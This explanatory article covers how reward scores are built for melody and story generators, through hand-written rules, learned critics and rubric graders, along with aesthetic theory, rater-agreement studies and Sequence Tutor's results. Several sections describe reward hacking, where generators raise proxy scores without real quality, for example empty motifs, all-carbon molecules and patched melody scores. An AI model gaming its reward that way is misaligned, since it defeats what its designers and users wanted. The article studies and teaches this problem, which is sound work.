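# Learned and hand-written reward signals for music, story and other generators that have no true measure of quality

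## Background: why a generator needs a score and where the score can come from

A melody generator is a computer program that composes a tune one note at a time. Most recent ones are neural networks trained to predict the next note in existing tunes. The network reads the opening of a tune, assigns a probability to each possible next note, and adjusts itself to give more probability to the one the composer wrote. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a small network this way on melodies from 30,000 songs. The network reached 92% accuracy in validation, but the melodies it generated wandered without a theme. In a sample of 100,000 of them, 63.3% of the notes fell in stretches of excessive repetition. Text generators of the period had a similar problem. They could spell and punctuate, but they changed topic so quickly that the result was close to nonsense.

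One remedy is to give each finished tune or story a score, or reward, and train the generator further to raise it. Nobody has a true score for a good melody, so somebody has to construct one, either by writing rules or by training a second model to judge. Training then pushes the generator toward whatever the constructed score favours.

### What next-element prediction aims at

Generators of music and of text rest on the same arithmetic. The model gives a probability to each element (a note, a word, a fragment of a word) in light of everything before it, and the probability of the whole sequence is the product:

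$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training raises the logarithm of this product, summed over every tune in the collection. The sum has no term for a theme, a climax or an ending. A note that spoils the final cadence lowers the sum exactly as much as an equally improbable note in bar three.

*Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) describes another mismatch, called exposure bias. During training the model always continues something a human wrote, but when it composes, it continues its own output. A mistake in bar two therefore becomes part of what it builds on in bar three.

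*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) cautions against concluding that the training objective is simply wrong, and the caution seems right. The product above is the probability of the whole tune, so a model that estimated it perfectly would reproduce human tunes in their full variety, including their themes and endings. But real models don't fit perfectly, and the objective gives no special weight to the errors that listeners mind most. Because the objective rewards resemblance to the collection, even a perfect fit would only produce tunes as good as those in it, with the same proportion of dull ones.

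With newer models, the problem appears later in a piece but still occurs. According to *Anchored Cyclic Generation* (2026), errors still accumulate in long pieces and erode their structure. *RPPNet* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as repeating and varying a theme across dozens of bars.

### Two ways to use a score

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-*n* selection, which means generating *n* tunes, scoring each one and keeping the highest-scoring, without changing the generator. In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, Liu and Tang (2026) asked a small language model for tunes that met between one and four stated requirements, such as a key, a metre, a length in bars or a final note, and wrote a program to check the results. A single attempt met every requirement 16% of the time. The best of eight attempts did so 39% of the time, and the best of 64 about 64%.

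Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator is called a policy, the notes so far are the state, choosing the next note is an action, and the score is the reward. In Liu and Tang's version, the generator writes eight tunes for the same request and the program scores them. It then subtracts the average of the eight scores from each tune's score and divides the result by their spread to get the tune's "advantage". Training makes the notes of an above-average tune more likely and those of a below-average tune less likely. A KL penalty, which grows as the generator's probabilities move away from their original values, limits the change. After 300 updates, a single attempt met every requirement 81% of the time, and taking the best of eight from the trained model raised that to 90%.

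Reinforcement learning therefore lets a judgment about the whole piece influence the individual notes, which training on prediction alone cannot do. *COMO* (2026), a paper on reading diagrams of molecules, explains that, in general, training on one element at a time cannot directly optimise a measure defined on the whole sequence, but reinforcement learning can, even when the measure is not differentiable.

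The scores have to differ. If all eight tunes get the same score, each one equals the average and the generator learns nothing. With a pass-or-fail score, this happened to 55% of Liu and Tang's groups over the first 50 updates. Partial credit cut the share to 31%. This is a practical reason to use finer-grained scores, whether or not the finer distinctions reflect anything a listener would notice.

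### Where checking stops

Scoring an arithmetic answer can be as simple as comparing it with the known one. The comparison provides a ground truth, a measure of quality that settles whether an output is good. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) includes mathematics and programming among the fields with such a measure, but notes that designers still have to decide what to reward besides correctness, and how much. Automatic checkers also make mistakes, although anyone who suspects one in arithmetic can redo the calculation. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites several studies in which checkers accepted responses that broke the task's requirements.

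A story has no existing measure of quality to rework into a score. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that open-ended writing "admits no such verifier". *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models is open-ended work such as creative writing, advice and brainstorming.

Melody seems to be only partly checkable. A program can check that a tune lasts sixteen bars. It can check the key less reliably, since a standard method of inferring the key from the notes agreed with the written key on only 75% of the 400 folk tunes that Liu and Tang tried. It cannot check whether the tune is good, and Liu and Tang say the most likely misuse of their work is to read a compliance score as a quality score.

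Recognising a good story is still probably easier than writing one, and Motwani and colleagues tested whether that holds for a language model judging its own work. The model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair, and kept the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, a stronger model whose verdicts the researchers treated as the ground truth, judged the chosen stories better than single attempts more than half the time, and the margin grew with the number of stories. The test shows that the smaller model's choices tended to agree with GPT-5.2's verdicts, but not whether readers would have chosen the same stories.

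### Rules, critics and graders

The obvious source of a score is a person who listens to every tune. Human rating was the most common method in evolutionary art and music, where programs breed new works from the highest-scoring old ones. Johnson (2016), in *Fitness in Evolutionary Art and Music*, counted 56 papers that relied on human reactions, 41 that used a fixed measure of quality and 8 that drew on a body of example works, with some papers in more than one group. But people are slow and inconsistent raters, as Romero, Machado and colleagues complain in *On the Development of Critics in Evolutionary Computation Artists*, and slowness matters most in music. Even Liu and Tang's modest training run used 14,400 tunes, so the score has to be computed without a listener.

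The remaining sources of a score are rules that people write down, critics that learn from data, and mixtures of the two. Imagine an eight-bar tune in C major that plays one two-bar figure four times without change, climbing from C to G and back each time.

A composer might score a tune by four rules worth a point each: every note belongs to C major, no leap exceeds an octave, the tune lasts exactly eight bars, and the last note is C. A tune that follows every rule scores four out of four.

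One way to build a learned critic is to play listeners thousands of pairs of tunes, record which tune they prefer in each pair, and train a network to give the preferred tune a higher score. A critic can also learn from a collection of admired tunes, without comparisons. Suppose the network gives our tune 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score may be low because the listeners got bored with tunes that never change, but the network outputs only the score, not the reason for it.

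In the mixture, people write the criteria, as they would write rules, and a trained language model decides whether the work meets each one. The list of criteria, usually weighted, is called a rubric, and the model is called a grader. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) requires each criterion to be explicit and separately checkable. For the tune, the rubric might be "a theme returns in varied form" (3 points), "the ending sounds final" (2) and "a person could sing it" (1). If the grader answers no, yes and yes, the tune gets three out of six.

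The three scores are full marks, near the bottom and half marks, and no fourth measurement exists that could show which is right. Each source of scores has general arguments in its favour. Briot, Hadjeres and Pachet (2017), in *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation*, relay the argument that learning copes with tasks too complex to describe by hand and that learned rules tend to be less brittle when the inputs change. Romero and colleagues agree that hand-written rules reflect one view of one style and adapt badly to others, but they also report that critics trained on examples often disappoint, partly because a representative set of examples is hard to assemble. Rubrics can score open-ended work, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that they depend strongly on the quality of the grader.

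### A short history

People used rules to judge computer-generated music before they could train a generator on those judgements. The program behind the *Illiac Suite* of 1957 generated notes at random and filtered them through rules, as Briot and colleagues recount. Evolutionary music systems of the 1990s, which *AI Methods in Algorithmic Composition* (Fernández and Vico, 2014) surveys, used both rules and trained critics. Gibson and Byrne used two neural networks to score melodies and rhythms in 1991. Spector and Alpern scored jazz improvisations with rules in 1994 and with a trained network in 1995. In 1996, Biles and colleagues tried to replace the human rater of a jazz program called GenJam with networks, but the networks failed to generalise from the human's ratings. Franklin applied reinforcement learning in 2001, in *Improvisation and Learning*, to a network that had first learned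 three Sonny Rollins melodies by prediction and then trained on seven jazz rules. In a typical run, its average rule score rose from −0.37 to 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Deep reinforcement learning adopted rewards learned from people's comparisons of two outputs in 2017, at first for simulated robots and video games, and Feng and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2022 that applied the method to language models. Rubrics were already used for evaluation, but Chen and colleagues date their rise as training rewards to 2025 and 2026.

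### Proxies and their faults

Every score described so far is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A specification problem is a gap between what the designers want and what the score rewards. Exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising the score without improving the quality it is meant to represent, or while making that quality worse. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) defines it slightly more widely, as any behaviour that diverges from the intended objective as a result of optimising a proxy.

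A score can be badly specified without the generator exploiting the flaw. Liu and Tang's requirements didn't address how many pitches a tune should use. About 29% of the generated tunes used three pitches or fewer before training, and about 23% did afterward, compared with none in a sample of 299 Irish folk tunes. Because the problem existed before training and changed little, it isn't evidence that the generator gamed its score.

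A generator can exploit the gap between its score and what people want only if a search finds that gap. Johnson describes a system that evolved images to please a face detector. Many of the results looked nothing like faces, because the search had found flaws in the detector. Johnson thought these images more interesting than faces would have been, so whether such a result is a fault depends on what somebody wanted. Fernández and Vico warn that evolutionary search tends to find such quirks in any score, and more so when a neural network computes it. Reinforcement learning is also a form of search. When Motwani and colleagues trained a story generator against a fixed rubric, the rubric score rose almost to its maximum, but the rate at which the stories beat the untrained model's did not consistently improve.

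A score can omit a requirement that seems too obvious to state. Franklin's first four rules came from conversations with a professional jazz musician and covered which notes suit which chord. None of them required the machine to play, which a musician would hardly think to mention, so Franklin had to add a rule that penalizes long rests.

Partial credit is a common reason a score rewards bad output by accident. Under Liu and Tang's formula, a scrap of notation that met two of four requirements without forming a tune would have scored 0.35 out of 1, so they added a check that gives zero to anything that fails to parse as a valid tune.

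Faults are easier to find in hand-written rules than in a learned critic. Anyone who reads music can go through a list of rules and notice that one is missing. Nobody can do that with a critic's millions of parameters, so its faults show up, if at all, in the tunes. With a rubric, people can read the criteria but not the model that grades against them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way to check the grader. A panel of three stronger models marks the same outputs again, and a criterion counts as met only when all three agree. Comparing the two sets of marks shows whether the grader is too lenient, but it can't show that the rubric is missing a criterion, because the panel uses the same rubric.

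## Deciding what the score should stand for when judges disagree

Nobody can tell that a rubric is missing a criterion, or that a critic has learned to reward the wrong qualities, without some idea of what the score should measure. But people who say that melodies and stories have no ground truth may mean different things by it.

### What "no ground truth" can mean

Sometimes the quality exists but takes a lot of work to measure. Suppose a songbook publisher wants tunes that ten-year-olds can sing back after two hearings. Anyone could find out whether a tune qualifies by teaching it to enough classes, but nobody could do that for every tune in a training run. The score is then a proxy for the result that test would give. Designers can estimate its error by running the test on a few dozen tunes.

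In other cases people agree about what a story contains but disagree about how much each thing matters. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, express this idea as a formula. They describe a story $x$ by measured features $x_1,\dots,x_d$, such as sentence length or variety of themes, and give each reader $j$ a personal set of weights $w_{jf}$:

$$U_j(x)=\sum_{f=1}^{d} w_{jf}\,x_f$$

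$U_j(x)$ is how much reader $j$ values story $x$. Two readers can agree on the value of every feature and still rank the stories in opposite orders, because they weight the features differently. A single score of this form has only one set of weights, so it represents one reader's priorities or a compromise that perhaps no reader holds. Measuring the stories more carefully doesn't help, because somebody still has to choose the weights.

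It may also be that a tune has no quality beyond people's reactions to it. In that case the score predicts what certain listeners would say about the tune, and it is wrong if they would say something else. No further fact about the tune could make those listeners wrong, or show which group is right when two groups disagree.

What a score stands for affects how a designer should interpret, for example, a musician's complaint that a high-scoring tune is dull. If the score stands for singability, the complaint is irrelevant, and a class of children can show whether the score was right by trying to sing the tune. If it stands for a weighting of qualities, the musician may simply care more about variety than the designer did. If it stands for the reactions of a group, the designer needs to know whether the musician belongs to that group and whether the other members are bored too. Most projects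 probably face a mixture of these cases.

### Sibley: why features don't add up to a quality

Hand-written rules rely on features that a program can detect. In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) argued that such features can never guarantee the qualities critics care about. He separated remarks that anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can make, such as that a fugue inverts its theme at a certain point, from remarks that require taste, such as that a poem is tightly knit. He accepted that the qualities critics care about depend on plain features, as a vase's delicacy depends on its colour and curve, but he denied that any list of plain features is enough to make a vase delicate.

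Sibley compared "delicate" with "intelligent", which also has no strict definition. Being good at chess can count only in favour of intelligence, and nobody can sensibly deny that a person with enough such abilities is intelligent. But paleness, slimness and gentle curves are typical of both delicate and insipid things, so a vase with all of them may be insipid. The same feature can also help one work and hurt another, as when regular metre gives one poem its strength and makes another monotonous. Sibley did allow that plain features can rule a quality out. For example, a painting that consists only of a few very pale bars can't be garish.

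If Sibley is right, we can use rules to reject a tune but not to certify one. The four rules in the earlier example gave full marks to a tune that repeated one figure without change. More rules would catch more such tunes, but never all of them. Sibley's argument covers qualities such as delicacy, and he treated whether a work is good overall as a separate question. But in a footnote he says he would also deny that "good" depends on criteria like balance and depth, which are much like the criteria people put in a rubric.

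His view gives only limited support to learning a critic from examples. He agreed that people learn aesthetic words from examples and not from rules. But he also imagined a man without taste who hides this by observing carefully and generalising. This man is often right, but a slight change in the object can make him wrong, because he guesses that it is delicate instead of seeing that it is. A critic trained on examples may have the same weakness.

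The main objection comes from the philosopher Eddy Zemach, whose argument Kulka presents in *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*. People often infer aesthetic qualities from plain descriptions, as when a friend recounts a film's plot and the listener concludes that the film must be dramatic. These conclusions can be wrong, but the description makes them more probable. Zemach compares a person without taste to a colour-blind physicist, who can sort red objects from green ones by measuring wavelengths.

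Kulka concedes that rules can support negative verdicts and descriptive words such as "tragic", but he thinks they can't support praise. If someone twisted the Mona Lisa's mouth and crossed her eyes, more than 99% of the picture would match the original, but the mystery would be gone. A wavelength corresponds to a colour in a lawlike way, but well-balanced paintings by Bellini, Jawlensky and Braque have nothing in common except their balance.

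The Mona Lisa example shows that a small change can matter enormously, but features may still carry information on average, and a score that is right more often than not could be useful. So Zemach seems to have the stronger argument for ordinary tunes. But reward training favours melodies that have the features, whether or not they are good, so a correlation between features and quality that holds across human melodies may not hold across generated ones.

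A rubric depends on words, so it matters which qualities words can convey. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,200 concepts in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. One language model labelled texts using a written instruction. Another saw only the labelled texts and tried to write an instruction that would reproduce the labels, and the researchers compared the two instructions on new texts. The models conveyed concepts well when they depended on local patterns, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Stronger models might be able to convey coherent worldbuilding in a story. For concepts such as "comic voice", the projected gains from stronger models levelled off before the models could convey the concept well, and giving examples helped little. But people had moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled to convey. Readers can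 therefore recognise some qualities that are hard to write into a rubric, which is a reason to ask them.

### Hume: which judges to trust

Asking readers requires deciding which readers to ask. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, David Hume took as the standard the joint verdict of "true judges", people who combine good sense and delicate feeling with practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. He began with the view that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who feels it, which seems to make everyone's taste equally good, but he thought nobody would take seriously a person who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton.

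Hume illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

A designer who followed Hume would train a critic on the verdicts of a few qualified people instead of polling the public, and would have them read each story more than once, since Hume thought a first reading confuses judgement. The designer would also rely less on rules, which Hume saw as generalisations about what has pleased people across countries and ages. He thought that a supposed fault isn't a fault if it pleases, so the designer should override a hand-written penalty when good judges like the tunes it penalises.

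The usual objection is that this is circular. In the philosopher Peter Kivy's version, which Windsor (2023) examines in *Not Circular*, good art is what good critics approve of, and good critics are those who approve of good art. Windsor replies that Hume has an independent way to identify good art, the test of time. Homer's poems, for example, pleased people in ancient Athens and still please people in London. We can draw rules from works that last, then use those rules to identify the people who notice what others miss.

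This reply suggests that designers could test prospective raters on old, admired works, perhaps by asking them to tell an original from a subtly damaged copy, and then let those who pass judge new works. But the test of time is slow and unsteady. Windsor notes that Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century to the early twentieth. Different arts may also need different kinds of judge. Windsor suggests that some dance music may be best appreciated while intoxicated, so a judge with the good sense Hume requires may be unsuited to it.

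Even ideal judges would sometimes differ. Hume thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that nobody could be blamed for it. His standard can rank Milton above Ogilby but can't settle whether Ovid is better than Horace, so a score based on his advice should be more reliable for large differences in quality than for small ones.

### How far readers agree

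Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), directly tested how the choice of judges affects ratings. They asked 60 people and 60 language models for stories of about five sentences built around three given words, and kept 431 stories. Two experts and three language models rated all of them, while 96 lay readers rated 273, with five ratings per story. The table shows the average creativity ratings out of 5 and, in the last column, the range of intraclass correlations across the qualities each group rated. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement within the group.

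| Judges | Stories by people | Stories by models | Agreement within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 0.43 to 0.71 |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The lay readers and the language models reached the opposite verdict from the experts. Experts gave higher marks to stories whose content differed from the other stories on the same words, while the other two groups gave such stories lower marks. Lay readers and language models also gave higher marks to stories with more distinct words, which made no detectable difference to the experts' marks. Agreement was highest among the language models. High agreement shows that judges respond to the same thing, which may not be something anyone wants in a story.

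The experts' judgments call for caution because they came from two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, not professional writers or editors. The students also guessed correctly 94% of the time whether a person or a model had written the story, so they may have marked down a style they recognised. Recognition can't be the whole explanation, since lay readers guessed correctly 81% of the time and still preferred the models' stories.

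*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found a similar split between experts and general readers in a larger study with better-qualified experts. The study collected 10,920 blind comparisons from 28 readers trained in graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. Each comparison paired an excerpt of up to 450 words by a human writer with one by a model, both in the style of a well-known author. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers' odds of choosing the model's excerpt for writing quality were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human's, compared with 1.82 times for general readers.

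The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and both groups preferred the model's writing, with odds of 1.87 for the expert readers and 5.42 for the general readers. So the experts had disliked the prose that prompting produced, partly because of its clichés, rather than machine prose in general.

The general readers barely agreed with one another about quality. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 in the first comparison, against 0.41 for the trained readers. Yet their overall preference for the models was statistically clear. Averaging over hundreds of people can give a precise estimate of the group's preference that still poorly predicts any one member's.

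Lay readers show a similar pattern with poetry. Porter and Machery (2024), cited by Marco and colleagues, found that they often preferred machine-written poems even to Shakespeare's. To explain such conflicts, Marco and colleagues analysed five earlier collections of ratings, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They predicted each reader's preferences from 17 textual features and found two clusters of readers. One, mostly lay readers, valued accessible but elaborate prose, while the other, mostly experts, valued thematic development, varied rhetoric and changes of feeling. Readers preferred the machine's story 58% of the time in a collection rated by business students and 2% of the time in one rated by critics and writers. Part of that difference must come from what they read, because the students compared a small model with average writers, while the critics compared larger models with stories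 from *The New Yorker*.

Lay readers do not always rate machine prose much higher than human prose. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people rated 100 stories from an online writing forum and 100 by language models almost equally creative, with averages of 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. A language model that rated the same stories gave every machine-written one a 5 for creativity. Its surprise ratings for the human-written stories had essentially no correlation with people's.

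Judges may also reach a different verdict on longer texts. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers of fiction compared human and machine translations of 8,000-word excerpts from recent books. They preferred the human translations, although they couldn't reliably tell which were which. Every automatic measure scored the machine translations higher. Hume warned of a florid kind of beauty that pleases at first and soon palls. That would fit the difference between five sentences and 8,000 words, but none of these studies varied length alone.

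Readers can also agree well. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), three people compared 44 pairs of stories. Their agreement was 0.78 on creativity and 0.75 on which story they would rather read, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, another scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Three readers are a very small sample, and one of them was the study's first author. Still, even allowing for the different scales, the range from 0.08 to 0.78 suggests that agreement depends heavily on who reads, what they compare and what question they answer. None of these studies covered melodies.

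### When the majority goes in a circle

Suppose three readers agree completely about the strengths of three stories and give them these marks:

| | Plot | Style | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Story B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Story C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ana cares only about plot, so she ranks the stories A, B, C. Ben cares only about style and ranks them B, C, A. Cleo cares only about originality and ranks them C, A, B.

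Now let them vote on pairs. Ana and Cleo prefer A to B. Ana and Ben prefer B to C. Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Each vote is two to one, and together they form a circle. A score $s$ that matched the majority would need

$$s(A)>s(B)>s(C)>s(A)$$

which is impossible, since no number is greater than itself. The Marquis de Condorcet described circles of this kind in the eighteenth century.

Adding up the marks gives each story a total of 6, but none of the readers thinks the stories are equal. Doubling the weight on plot breaks the tie, with totals of 9, 8 and 7, but this just reproduces Ana's ranking. A knockout contest also produces a winner, but the winner depends on the order of the matches. C wins if A meets B first, and A wins if B meets C first.

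Many disagreements don't produce circular preferences. If readers fall into two camps, the larger camp wins every vote and the score represents only that camp. A critic trained on everyone's choices can instead average opposed tastes into one that few people share.

### What the designer has to choose and record

The designer has to make these choices, starting with whose judgement counts, because the data can't settle them. "Human preference" is too vague a description, since Ismayilzada and colleagues could reverse the ranking of people and models by changing the raters. A useful record includes the number of judges, how the designer found them, their experience, how well they agreed and how the designer combined their answers. If two groups disagree, keeping a separate score for each preserves information that a combined score would lose.

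The designer also has to choose which qualities to score, and judges asked for separate marks may not measure separate things. Ismayilzada and colleagues asked experts and language models to mark stories for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness. The experts' marks for the four qualities correlated with one another at 0.83 to 0.89, and the models' at 0.92 to 0.99, so the models' four marks gave little more information than one. Before weighting such marks, it is worth checking that some stories score high on one quality and low on another.

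What the score should stand for also depends on how it will be used. A score based on 450-word excerpts may not suit a novel, and one based on this year's listeners may not suit future listeners. In *Artificial Music Critics*, Romero, Machado and Santos Ares argued that the value of a work depends on its cultural context, so an artificial critic has to adapt as the context changes. They proposed testing critics in stages, beginning with tasks that have right answers. Their network correctly identified the composer of 100 out of 106 test pieces, which shows that it had learned real differences between composers but not that it could judge quality. Later stages would compare a critic's scores with people's and, finally, have a mixed society of people and programs judge the critic's opinions.

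For a story generator, the record might show that in spring 2026, 40 parents who subscribe to a bedtime-story service compared pairs of 500-word stories and chose the one they would rather read aloud, with the majority deciding each pair. An editor who later wants to use the score to sort submissions to a literary magazine could then see that it reflects which stories these parents preferred to read aloud, and that nobody asked them about originality.

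## Writing the score by hand, and how generators exploit the rules

Once a designer has decided what the score should represent, the most direct way to build it is to write rules. One example is Sequence Tutor, the small melody network whose early tunes were full of repeated notes. The network is now outdated, with 100 memory cells, while current generators have billions of parameters. But its developers published the rules, some of the weights and the results for each rule, so we can still trace how particular rules changed the music.

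### Sequence Tutor's rules and reward

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, drew on one page of Robert Gauldin's textbook of eighteenth-century counterpoint. Their rules favoured melodies with these features:

- Every note belongs to the same key.
- The melody begins and ends on the tonic, the home note of the key (C in C major).
- No note sounds more than four times in a row, unless a rest or a held note breaks the run.
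- The melody doesn't closely resemble itself shifted by one, two or three beats. A penalty applies when the correlation exceeds 0.15.
- The melody moves mostly by small steps, with some larger harmonious intervals, and avoids awkward intervals and leaps of more than an octave.
- After a leap of a fifth or more, the melody eventually turns back in the opposite direction. Two leaps in the same direction lose points.
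- The highest note occurs only once, and so does the lowest.
- The melody contains motifs, or short musical ideas. The program counted any bar with three or more different notes as a motif.
- Motifs return later in the melody.

*Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), a plain-language account from Magenta, the Google project behind the work, describes these rules as "somewhat arbitrary" and a first attempt that someone with musical training could easily improve.

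The rules supplied only part of the reward. For each note, the network received

$$r(s,a)=\log p(a\mid s)+\frac{r_T(a,s)}{c}$$

Here $s$ is the melody so far and $a$ is the next note. The probability $p(a\mid s)$ comes from the reference model, a fixed copy of the network from before the reward training. Its logarithm is close to zero for a note that often follows such an opening in real songs, and strongly negative for one that rarely does. The term $r_T(a,s)$ is the total points from the rules. A smaller constant $c$ gives the rules more influence relative to the reference model. The researchers used $c=0.5$, which doubles every rule's points.

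Each excessively repeated note lowered the score by 100 points, or 200 after the doubling. A note with a one-in-a-million chance of coming next has a log-probability of about −14, so no ordinary difference in probability could outweigh the penalty, and it was in effect a ban. Having a unique highest or lowest note added only 3 points, which the network received only when the melody ended.

### What the training changed

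Jaques and colleagues trained three versions of the network with slightly different learning algorithms, then generated 100,000 melodies from each version and from the original. The table gives the results for ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible note.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in an excessively repeated run | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% |
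| Melodies that start on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% |
| Large leaps that the melody resolves | 77.2% | 91.1% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% |
| Melodies with a unique lowest note | 49.4% | 51.9% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% |

The heavily penalised repetition disappeared, but unique highest notes became rarer. The researchers attributed this mainly to the small reward for unique notes. Its timing probably mattered too, because the reward came at the end and training halved the value of a future reward at every sixteenth-note step. After the doubling, the reward was worth 6 points, but less than 0.0001 to a note chosen one bar before the end. It therefore did almost nothing to discourage the network from repeating a highest note it had chosen in the second bar.

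The motif results show how a generator can satisfy a definition without achieving its purpose. A motif matters in music largely because the listener hears it again. The network learned to put three different notes in a bar, which was enough to count as a motif. After training, three-quarters of the notes were in such bars, but only about one note in 900 was in a motif that was repeated.

The network also played slightly more notes outside the key than before. It had already learned from songs to stay in key almost perfectly, so the rule could improve little, and pursuing the other rules may have made it less accurate at staying in key.

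To test whether the melodies had improved, the researchers asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare pairs of melodies, and collected 192 ratings. Listeners clearly preferred all three trained versions to the original. But the original was easy to beat because it was often dull and kept repeating notes. The test also included no melodies written by people.

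The test also can't show which rules helped. In one trained version, 28.7% of the notes were outside the key and no melody started on the tonic, yet listeners preferred it to the original. All three trained versions had stopped repeating notes excessively, and this change may account for much of the improvement.

### When the rules are the whole reward

The researchers also trained a version on the rules alone, without the $\log p(a\mid s)$ term. The average log-probability of its notes under the reference model fell to −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, or 1 in 38. The network had 38 options at each step, so this is about the probability each note would have if chosen uniformly at random.

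The network had learned to follow the rules, so its notes weren't random. But an enormous number of melodies follow the rules, and few of them resemble songs. This reward didn't favour those few, so the network drifted away from what it had learned from 30,000 songs. The $\log p(a\mid s)$ term limits that drift, much as a KL penalty does.

However, the reference model assigns too much probability to repeated notes, and the trained version that relied most directly on its probabilities still produced some runs of the same note. The term that keeps the melodies song-like therefore also encourages the repetition that the rules were meant to fix.

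A network could exploit incomplete rules in other fields too. Suppose a company looking for new drugs trains a network to write molecules as strings of letters, where C stands for carbon. If the reward only checks that each string describes a possible molecule, the network can earn the maximum reward by writing a long chain of Cs every time.

A chemist can see at once that a bare chain of carbon atoms isn't a promising drug. When a music generator exploits its scoring rules in a similar way, the flaw might be harder to recognise, because a listener could mistake it for a style.

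### A worked example

A small invented example shows why adding penalties may not be enough. Suppose a designer scores eight-note melodies in C major by four rules:

- Each note in the key earns 1 point.
- Starting on middle C earns 2 points, and so does ending on middle C. (Every C in the melodies below is middle C.)
- Each move between neighbouring notes earns 1 point if it is no larger than a whole step, the distance from C to D.
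- A highest note that occurs only once earns 3 points.

The highest possible score is 8 + 4 + 7 + 3 = 22.

The melody C–E–G–A–G–E–D–C climbs to a peak and comes back down. It gets 8 points for key, 4 for its first and last notes, 4 for small moves and 3 for its single high A, for a total of 19. The melody C–C–C–C–C–C–D–C gets full marks, because all its notes are in the key, it starts and ends on C, none of its moves is larger than a whole step, and its highest note, D, occurs once.

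The designer notices this and subtracts 10 points if any note sounds more than twice in a row. The one-note melody's score drops to 12, but C–B–C–B–C–C–D–C still gets 22, even though it never moves more than one step away from C.

So the designer patches the score again, adding 3 points for using at least five different notes. The best possible score is now 24, and C–D–E–F–G–F–D–C reaches it, though it is little more than a scale exercise.

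| Melody | Four rules | After the first patch | After both patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| C–E–G–A–G–E–D–C (arch) | 19 | 19 | 22 |
| C–C–C–C–C–C–D–C (one note) | 22 | 12 | 12 |
| C–B–C–B–C–C–D–C (wobble) | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| C–D–E–F–G–F–D–C (scale) | 21 | 21 | 24 |

Each patch got rid of the dull melody that the designer had noticed, but another dull melody then scored highest. The designer could stop rewarding small moves, but then the arch and the scale would both score 18. The patches did some good, since a scale is probably better than a single repeated note. But the designer can only patch faults that somebody has noticed, and the generator can still learn to exploit the others.

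### Faults that hand-written rules share

The most basic fault is a missing rule, as in the example, where no rule described what makes the arch more appealing than the scale. Rules can be missing even after careful study of a style. In *Automated composition of Galician Xota*, Mira, Coutinho and colleagues (2023) adapted Sequence Tutor's method to a folk dance from north-west Spain. They found that the second half of a verse often repeats the first half starting on a different note, but they left this out of their rules. They concluded only after a musicologist had assessed the results that this kind of repetition seems crucial to the style.

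Rules can also conflict. In the worked example, a melody that starts and ends on middle C and stays in the key can't earn both the variety bonus and all seven points for small moves, because seven small steps away from middle C and back can reach at most four different notes. Sequence Tutor's rules conflict in a similar way, since a motif that includes the melody's highest note can't be repeated unchanged without breaking the rule that the highest note occurs only once. In such cases, the weights determine which rule the generator breaks, whether or not the designer considered the conflict.

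The weights are hard to justify. Jaques and colleagues could have changed them to increase compliance with the rules, but kept the ones that produced what they considered the most pleasant melodies, so a score that looked like music theory also reflected their own taste. Choosing the rules involves similar judgements. Kotecha, who was not a professional musician, adapted the rules to Bach in *Bach2Bach* (2018) and chose the ones that seemed most salient.

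A rule's weight also doesn't show how much influence the rule will have. Mira and colleagues found that the network learned a rule more easily when it applied often, early in the piece and to simple behaviour. For example, compliance with a rule about starting a section with a rest rose by more than 70 percentage points in four of their experiments, while compliance with a rule about ending a section with rests rose by less than 10 points in almost all of them. They spent more time tuning the reward values than on any other part of the project.

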